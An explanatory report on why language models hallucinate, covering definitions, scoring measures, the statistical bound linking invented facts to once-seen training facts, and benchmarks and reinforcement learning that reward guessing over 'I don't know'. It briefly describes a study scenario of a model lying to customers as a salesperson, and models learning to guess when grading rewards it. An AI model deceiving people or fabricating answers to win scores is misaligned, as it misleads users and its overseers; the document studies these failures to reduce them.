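# Why language models make things up when an answer is demanded, and whether reflecting first helps

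## Hallucination, abstention and reflection: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as does a growing amount of other software. The models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a widely used chatbot. The company's researchers asked it for the title of the doctoral dissertation by one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also got three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

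Made-up answers like this are commonly called hallucinations. The chatbot could have abstained by replying "I don't know". One proposed remedy is to have the model reflect before it answers, but whether that works depends a good deal on which outcomes one counts.

### How a model comes to produce answers

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes: a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In next-token prediction, the model takes all the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). For a text of three tokens, a, b and c, with the upright bar read as "given", that comes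 to

$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid a, b).$$

In this formula, "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other. After a question about a birthday, the more probability the model gives to calendar dates, the less is left for "I don't know".

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, to make the token that actually came next more probable. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The result is a "base model", which is good at continuing text but hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions.

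Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into something people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model's desirable outputs and penalise the rest. The reward can be based on people's ratings of which responses they prefer, or on a check of correctness, as with a maths problem or a piece of code. Preference ratings can reward wrong answers, since a rater may like an answer because it sounds confident.

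### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a plausible, specific statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the information available to the model, including its training data and anything the user supplied with the question. A chatbot that makes up a birthday has hallucinated even if the date happens to be right.

Researchers define hallucination differently, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures. OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements", depends only on whether a statement is true. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead judge whether it is consistent with the training data and the input. They give the example of a model whose training data stop in September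 2023. After the 2024 Paris Games, someone asks it about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, so it is a hallucination under OpenAI's definition, but Bang and colleagues class it as outdated knowledge because the training data support it. The difference matters for any remedy that relies on reflection, because reflection cannot give a model information it never received.

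Contradicting a supplied text is a separate fault. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it contradicts the text, so Bang and colleagues would call it an "intrinsic" hallucination. Their "extrinsic" kind is content that goes beyond the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. This report is mainly about invention where the source lacks the information, whether that source is the training data or a document the user supplied.

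A reasoning slip is an error a model makes even though it has everything it needs to answer. For example, models miscount the letters in a word given in the question because, as Kalai and colleagues explain, they process tokens rather than letters. A private person's birthday, by contrast, is an arbitrary fact that a model has to remember because it follows from no pattern. Many writers, including Kalai and colleagues, use "hallucination" for both kinds of error. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also counts reasoning failures as hallucinations, but it reserves "confabulation" for answers given without enough knowledge, which often change when the question is asked again. Kalai's three birthdays fit that description well. The distinction matters for reflection because working through the steps may well correct a miscount but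 has no obvious way of supplying a missing date.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a false statement as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct answer. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, add the condition that the speaker has an ulterior objective. They imagine a model acting as a salesperson that has full information about a product's weaknesses, is instructed to sell it, and gives customers false assurances. They measure the rate of hallucination as the chance of a false answer to a plain question, and the rate of lying as the chance of a false answer when the prompt gives the model a reason to deceive, on questions it can otherwise answer.

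The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models built to reason at length carry an internal signal that a problem has no solution, yet often fail to abstain. Ignorance doesn't describe this failure well, and there is no sign of an ulterior aim either.

### Questions without an answer, and questions without an answer for this model

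A model knows a fact, in the loose sense used in this field, if it reliably produces that fact when asked. Some questions are beyond what a given model knows, though many people or another model could answer them. Others have no answer that anyone could give. For example, HalluLens includes requests for information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, so any details a model gives about its stock are invented.

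An abstention is a response that gives no answer and says so, such as "I don't know" or "the text does not say". *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts a response that points out what is wrong with the question as an abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the research, analyzes abstention based on whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident in its answer, and whether answering would conflict with human values. Abstentions based on values, such as a chatbot declining to help build a weapon, are a different subject.

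Abstaining is always right when nobody could answer the question. It is also right when the model lacks the relevant fact, though a model that had learned the fact should answer. But a model can also abstain when it has learned the answer. Bang and colleagues test for this with questions from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models, and they count an "I don't know" as a "false refusal". Whether a rise in abstentions is an improvement therefore depends on the questions.

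### Correct, wrong, abstained

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, leaving aside answers that are half right. For example, on a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model might answer 50 correctly, answer 20 wrongly and abstain on 30.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly: 50 out of 100, or 50%.
- The error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly: 20 out of 100, or 20%.
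- The guess rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct: 20 out of 20 + 30, or 40%.
- Coverage is the share of questions on which the model gives an answer at all: 70 out of 100, or 70%.
- Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions the model chose to answer: 50 out of 70, or about 71%.

"Hallucination rate" can mean several of these. OpenAI uses the phrase for the error rate, and so do Kalai and colleagues, which would make it 20% here. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses it for the guess rate, which makes it 40%. HalluLens divides wrong answers by attempted ones, which makes it 29%, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) also leaves abstentions out of the denominator for one of its two rates. All of these numbers are right, but comparing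 one firm's 20% with another's 40% doesn't show which model makes more up.

AA-Omniscience's main figure, the net score, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, scaled to run from −100 to 100. In the example it is 50 − 20 = 30. (The benchmark also has a class for partly correct answers: where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" falls into it. Such answers add nothing to the net score, but they do enter the denominator of the guess rate.)

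The measures differ more when the model's behaviour changes. The table compares the original example with three variants, all invented. In the first variant, the model never abstains, and of its 30 extra answers, 3 are right by luck and 27 are wrong. In the second, it abstains on 20 more questions, 12 of which it would have got right. In the third, it has learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else has changed.

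| | Original | Never abstains | More cautious | Knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 50 / 20 / 30 | 53 / 47 / 0 | 38 / 12 / 50 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 53% | 38% | 70% |
| Error rate | 20% | 47% | 12% | 20% |
| Guess rate | 40% | 100% | 19% | 67% |
| Coverage | 70% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Selective accuracy | 71% | 53% | 76% | 78% |
| Net score | 30 | 6 | 26 | 50 |

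On accuracy alone, the model that never abstains beats the original, although it makes more than twice as many errors. The cautious model halves the guess rate, yet has a worse net score than the original because it gives 8 fewer wrong answers but also 12 fewer correct ones. The model in the last column makes exactly as many errors as the original and gives more correct answers, but its guess rate is 67% rather than 40% because it abstains less often. A guess rate should therefore be read alongside accuracy.

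Calibration measures how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still hallucinate often. If it gives its best candidate for a birthday a probability of 5% and states that date anyway, the date will probably be wrong even though the probability was accurate. Good calibration makes sensible abstention possible, but the system must also be set up to answer "I don't know" when the probability is low.

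### Output pressure

Output pressure is anything in training, grading or the request that makes giving some answer pay better than abstaining.

The pressure from training begins with next-token prediction. A sentence that starts "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so a model trained on such sentences will tend to produce one, whether or not the correct date appeared in its training data.

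Grading adds to this when a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring if it guesses "September 10", but is certain to get zero if it says "I don't know". Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so the grading affects what they train and release.

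The user controls one source of pressure to answer, the request itself. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave models a customer-support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed and asked what the customer felt. The question was designed to be unanswerable. A model replying in prose can say that there is no transcript, but much commercial software asks for a filled-in form, with a required "sentiment" field that accepts only a few fixed values. An escape value is an option, such as "insufficient_evidence", that lets the model report that evidence is missing. Without one, the model must either make up a feeling or break the form's rules.

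### Reflection before the answer

A reflection step is any text a model generates before its final answer that could change that answer. It comes in three forms.

Thinking is open-ended reasoning text with no specific instruction to check anything. Models trained to produce it are called reasoning models, and many have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long they think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and then defends that answer line by line. The reasoning model tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean. The riddle contains all the evidence needed to solve it, unlike a question about a stranger's birthday.

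A self-check is a procedure in which a model tests a draft answer by sampling again, asking itself questions or criticising the draft. Kalai and colleagues use a very simple one, in which the model answers the same question twice, independently, and abstains if the answers disagree. This would have caught the different birthdays a model gave for Kalai, but it would miss an error that the model makes both times.

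Trained reflection is a step in which a model has been trained to decide whether to answer at all. Developers reward or demonstrate this use of the step so that the model says "I don't know" when it searches its memory and finds nothing. Ordinary thinking also comes from training, but mostly from rewards for reaching the right result.

In all these forms, the same network writes both the reflection and the answer, with the same habits from training and often under the same demand for an answer. It is therefore an open question whether reflecting makes answers truer, makes the model abstain more, or only makes it more persuasive. If reflecting made answers truer, some of the 20 wrong answers on the invented test would become correct. If it made the model abstain more, wrong answers would become abstentions, probably along with some of the 50 correct ones. If it only made the model more persuasive,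 the counts would stay at 50 correct, 20 wrong and 30 abstentions, but the model would defend its wrong answers line by line, as in the sugar cube example.

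## How next-token training produces invented facts

DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply with a day and month only "if you know". On three attempts in May 2025, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, although the real date is in the autumn.

Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, since models pick up the misconceptions that people write down. They are an unlikely source of three different birthdays for one computer scientist. The September 2025 preprint behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, rules them out by assumption: every training text is true. It then proves that a well-trained base model will still invent facts. (The four published a later version in *Nature* in April 2026.)

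### Why true text is not enough

Some models would never invent anything. One could answer "I don't know" to everything, and another could recite training documents at random. But pretraining aims at neither. Its objective is to make a quantity called the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution that the training text comes from, $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts drawn from $p$. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the texts that turn up, including ones it has not seen before. The reciting model gives a new sentence a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite because minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. The model that only writes "I don't know" also has infinite loss, for the same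 reason.

Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the model's training data. A new text about that birthday will probably state a date, but the model can't predict which one. Its best prediction spreads the probability evenly over 365 days, for a loss of log 365, or about 5.9. But when the software draws an answer from those probabilities, it produces one specific date, which is false 364 times out of 365.

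*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the difference between predicting words and asserting facts with a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind from scratch will nearly always be wrong. It is also unlikely to stop and write that it doesn't know, because the people who wrote its training text rarely did so.

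It is tempting to blame the habit of writing one token at a time. A model may start a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have no true way to finish it. OpenAI's preprint rejects this as a statistical explanation. Since the next-token probabilities multiply out to that of the whole text, a system trained on whole documents at once would have the same target and the same problem. (Token-by-token writing may still add errors of its own, because of limits on what a network can compute at each step.)

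### Turning a text generator into a classifier

The preprint derives how often such a model must err by starting from a simpler task, deciding whether a finished statement is valid. Researchers have studied errors in this kind of yes-or-no classification for decades, and the proof applies their results to text generation.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the number of statements in each. The training text contains only statements in $V$. The generative error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a statement generated by the model $\hat{p}$ is in $E$, and therefore false.

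The classification task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its test items are valid statements drawn from $p$, and the other half are false statements drawn at random from $E$, each equally likely. Any language model can take this test if one sets a threshold on its probabilities: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an "error" otherwise. The share of test items that this procedure gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The main theorem, in its version without prompts, is

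$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The last term measures miscalibration at the threshold. If $A$ is the set of statements above the threshold, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$ is the gap between how often the model produces such statements and how often they occur in real text. With prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false ones, and the threshold changes to match.

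The proof matches each kind of classification mistake with errors in the generated text. A false statement above the threshold has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, because half the test is split equally among the false statements. The model generates that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice its weight. False statements above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

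The classifier also errs on true statements at or below the threshold. Let $B$ be the set of all statements at or below it. Real text falls in $B$ with probability $p(B)$, and since real text is half of the test, these mistakes contribute $p(B)/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The model must generate statements from $B$ with probability at least $p(B) - \delta$. Little of that probability can fall on true statements, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and the model gives each one in $B$ no more than $1/|E|$, for a total of at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$, falls on false statements. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

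The theorem can be checked on a small case with one person whose birthday is not in the training data, 365 possible dates and no option to abstain. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. This is right for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date's probability is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.73%.

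The bound is weak if $\delta$ is large, so we need a reason to expect good calibration. One way to adjust a model is to multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by some factor, then rescale so that the total is still one. For a factor very close to 1, the loss changes at a rate of magnitude exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training a network flexible enough to make it should lead to a small $\delta$. This leaves room for exceptions, but OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 fit it. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that choosing among four letters differs from generating statements, so the measurements support the argument only indirectly.

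### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the theorem, we need to know how often a model will be asked about a fact that was not in its training text. OpenAI's preprint calculates this for arbitrary facts. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible ones and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Each training text on a question gives either the correct answer or "I don't know".

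The estimate rests on an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Take one example out of a collection and see whether the rest still contains a copy. It doesn't exactly when the example appeared once. So the share of examples that appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new, a quantity known as the missing mass. The preprint's version is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$: the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model for which

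$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays that is 364.

The birthdays of people who never appear in the training text can't have influenced the model, so the proof can treat them as if they were chosen at random after training. No classifier can do better than a coin flip on those people, on average. Any classifier's error rate on the whole test is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and the main theorem doubles this bound.

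In OpenAI's example, 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training set, so one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Suppose the set has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second term then subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, leaving a minimum of roughly 18% for a calibrated model. In a smaller set of one million statements with the same 20%, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

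The model may have memorised the birthdays of all the people whom the text mentions only once. Their number matters because it shows how many other people the text never mentioned. The preprint describes a calibrated learner that remembers every birthday it has read, even once. For everyone else, it abstains exactly as often as the training text would and otherwise picks a random date. In the case with 100 million statements, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so there is little room to raise the lower bound. Being able to say "I don't know" doesn't help a base model much because, like this learner, it says so about as often as people do in writing, and people seldom write about birthdays they don't know.

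Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result, presented at a 2024 conference. They called facts that appear once in the training data "monofacts" and showed that the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate, minus miscalibration and correction terms that are small when data are plentiful and falsehoods far outnumber facts. Their setting did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". The result also relied on a regularity assumption, that after seeing the training data there is no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The later preprint adds prompts and abstentions and derives the earlier bound from the classification theorem.

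### Capitals, references and letters

No rule predicts that France's capital is Paris, just as no rule predicts a person's birthday. But many texts repeat the names of capitals, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate the theorem implies. The same goes for Einstein's birthday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as its example of a fact that a model can learn only through repetition. By contrast, base models rarely make spelling mistakes or mismatch brackets, which OpenAI attributes to the consistent patterns that spelling and brackets follow. Likewise, a model that has learned how numbers work can compare two numbers it has never seen together.

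At the other extreme are posts about what somebody ate for lunch. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of these might appear only once in the training data. A calibrated model would then invent about half of what it writes on the subject. They doubt that even a very large corpus would contain everything twice, because developers remove duplicate documents and because, in many natural collections, the share of items that occur once stays about the same as the collection grows.

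Invented references don't fit this explanation. They are among the most notorious hallucinations, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for a filing that cited made-up cases. But the title of a published article tends to appear in many places, such as the author's CV, a university page and several competing indexes. If so, few titles are singletons, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that nothing statistical forces a model to make them up. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a network's weights must store much more than article titles. That would also explain why looking references up in a database helps, even if the database is built entirely from the training text.

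OpenAI's preprint puts such failures in a general category called poor models. Its main theorem implies that if no setting of a model's weights makes it a good classifier, it will generate errors however often the facts appear. The preprint's example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't do better than 50% at choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Letter counting is another example. When asked for the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and got 1.

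The singleton argument doesn't cover invented claims about a document the user supplies, either. In principle, a system could compare its draft with the document and remove whatever the document doesn't support. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such hallucinations must occur.

### Experiments with controlled training data

Checking the singleton bound directly requires counting how often each fact occurs across all its phrasings and knowing how often it occurs in text at large. Synthetic data make both manageable. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 samples of film facts that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often facts repeated to move the share of monofacts from 0% to 100%,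 and the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. In a perfectly calibrated model, it should have risen twice as steeply. But these models also became less calibrated as monofacts increased, which the bound allows for.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two T5 models and two versions of GPT-2 on synthetic biographies. All four are small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Again, the models hallucinated less when the training data contained fewer monofacts.

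In a test of calibration, they kept monofacts at about 28% and trained the smallest T5 model as usual, then showed it 5% of the examples ten times each in the last stage. The model became overconfident about those examples and its calibration got worse, but its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it. Results were weaker for the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Late repetition increased their hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. If the effect carries over to large models, routinely removing duplicates from training data could increase hallucinations, which developers may not have considered.

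This is decent evidence for the direction of the theory but little evidence of how large the effect is in practice. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied too much between models to treat the bound as an equation. They used artificial data and small models. The published paper's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite their paper's blunt title, Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as a proof that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's preprint limits the claim of inevitability to base models. A program could avoid hallucinating entirely if it used a list of answers and a calculator to give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

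The theorem's calibration term allows for such programs. If 95% of the training texts on birthdays give a date and the rest abstain, a model that always abstains puts all its probability on a response that makes up 5% of real text. Its $\delta$ is therefore 0.95, which is large enough that the bound no longer guarantees any errors. This model makes no errors, but it predicts text very badly. The theorem therefore explains how hallucinations originate in base models, because the better a base model predicts text, the more it has to guess at arbitrary facts when it writes. Post-training can reduce the guessing by sacrificing some calibration, and Kalai and Vempala note that it does so in practice. OpenAI attributes the hallucinations that remain largely to how benchmarks score abstentions.

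Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework to study a simpler property than calibration, which they call innovation: the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't remove the problem by itself. The result depends on the regularity assumption, under which all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can produce new sums that are correct. For arbitrary facts, the result strongly suggests that a model can avoid hallucinating only if it sticks to what it has read or abstains.

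Other papers make a much stronger claim, that no language model can be free of hallucination. They argue from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, list all the models in a given class, $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$, and all possible inputs, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. They then define a "ground truth" whose answer differs from that of $h_0$ on $s_0$, from that of $h_1$ on $s_1$, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. If the true answer to each input differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that neither size nor better training can help.

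The proof is valid, but it has little to do with invented birthdays. Its ground truth is a function built to contradict the models, with no connection to any question a user would ask. More importantly, Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) makes this explicit with an example that asks a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. The paper treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task, which is correct, but a model that refuses has not made up a fact.

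A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make errors in practice. For example, there are infinitely many inputs longer than a billion characters, and nobody will ever type one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single ground truth makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, but still argues that such errors can be made too rare to matter.

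*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows precisely how much of the computability argument still holds for yes-or-no questions when a system may abstain. In some areas of mathematics, a program that must always answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong, which follows from results of the 1930s. A program that may abstain can avoid every error, but it answers fewer questions. Take a consistent formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No program can say yes to everything the theory proves and no to everything it refutes, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program that is never wrong must therefore sometimes abstain on questions that the theory settles. This limit doesn't apply to birthdays, because a list of them is finite and a program can look a name up and abstain if it isn't there.

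## How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers can try to correct the guessing that base models learn during post-training, and they have partly succeeded. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. They attribute the remaining hallucinations largely to tests that score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer.

Other bad habits are easier to remove than guessing. One example in OpenAI's preprint is chatbots starting too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can write a single test for this habit and train it away without lowering the model's score on any other test. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on every test that counts only correct answers, because some of the guesses it gives up would have been right.

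### Why guessing can't lose

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p,$$

while abstaining always scores 0. Guessing therefore never does worse than abstaining, and it does better whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that such a guess always exists. The model may have any beliefs about which answers the grader will accept, as long as the list of possible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them. Then, with $r$ running over the possible answers,

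$$\sum_{r} \Pr[r \text{ is accepted}] \;\geq\; \Pr[\text{at least one } r \text{ is accepted}] = 1.$$

Terms that add up to at least 1 can't all be zero, so at least one guess has a chance of scoring. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model that can search the web, since a guess still loses no points when the search fails.

The gain from guessing may be tiny, though. Guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays would add fewer than three correct answers on average, while guessing blindly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options would add 250. The incentive to guess is about ninety times as strong on the multiple-choice test as on birthdays, which are the kind of arbitrary fact that base models are especially prone to invent.

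The proof also doesn't cover questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. BBQ, a test of social bias, has many of these. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and a model asked who probably planted the bomb gets the point for abstaining.

### What popular benchmarks give for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each rank models on a single test, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert-level questions. For each benchmark, the researchers checked the scoring rules for whether the main score was strictly right-or-wrong and whether a model could earn any credit for abstaining.

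Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. They include multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, maths problems with a reference answer, and SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes the tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. The survey lists it as giving partial credit, but Kalai and colleagues inferred from its rubric that a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest abstention. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. They did not test how the grader scores actual abstentions.

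The survey covers benchmarks chosen for their influence, so it doesn't show what share of all tests penalise abstention. HELM's full collection has hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But developers do advertise results on the surveyed benchmarks. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on the same tests.

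A bigger limitation is that many of the ten tests mainly measure reasoning, programming or following instructions. A model that learns to guess at maths problems won't necessarily invent birthdays, so the argument needs evidence that learning to guess on one kind of task leads to guessing on others.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. OpenAI used it to compare its o4-mini model with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which Kalai and colleagues call GPT-5-mini. They later ran both models again, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

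| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the 2025 figures, o4-mini wins on accuracy by two points with almost three times as many errors. When it gives an answer, it is right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5-mini. On the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, o4-mini gets −51 and GPT-5-mini gets −4. (A program that abstained on everything would beat both, with a score of 0.)

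With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly been right to abstain, and o4-mini's earlier lead had come from more guessing rather than from greater knowledge.

### Choosing models by their scores

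A scoring rule that rewards guessing affects a model only if the scores influence how the model is developed. For example, if developers choose between versions of a model by accuracy, they will tend to choose the version that guesses more.

Grading by accuracy alone can also lead developers to reject methods that reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested their self-check, in which a model answers twice, on four frontier models. It reduced both errors and accuracy in all four. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, for example, fell from 49% to 42%.

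It is harder to tell from outside how much developers rely on accuracy. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, quoted in OpenAI's preprint, found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". Kalai and colleagues also cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as a case where SimpleQA accuracy was a headline figure, contrary to the intentions of the test's creators.

OpenAI's releases give mixed evidence on whether models are selected for accuracy. The company released GPT-5-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. But according to the website Live in the Future, its April 2026 model GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience with a guess rate of nearly nine in ten, so it answered well over a third of all the questions wrongly. The site presents this as the inevitable result of judging models by accuracy, but one model's scores aren't enough to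 separate the effect of selection from the effects of everything else in its training.

### Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards

Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing more directly in reinforcement learning, where the grade itself changes the model's weights. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Each problem was followed by an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

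They tested the models before and after training on three sets of unanswerable questions. These were 600 maths word problems, 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered to make them unanswerable, and 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Refusal rates fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% after. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at most 1% of the questions in each set. Even before training, the models' average refusal rates were 20% or less.

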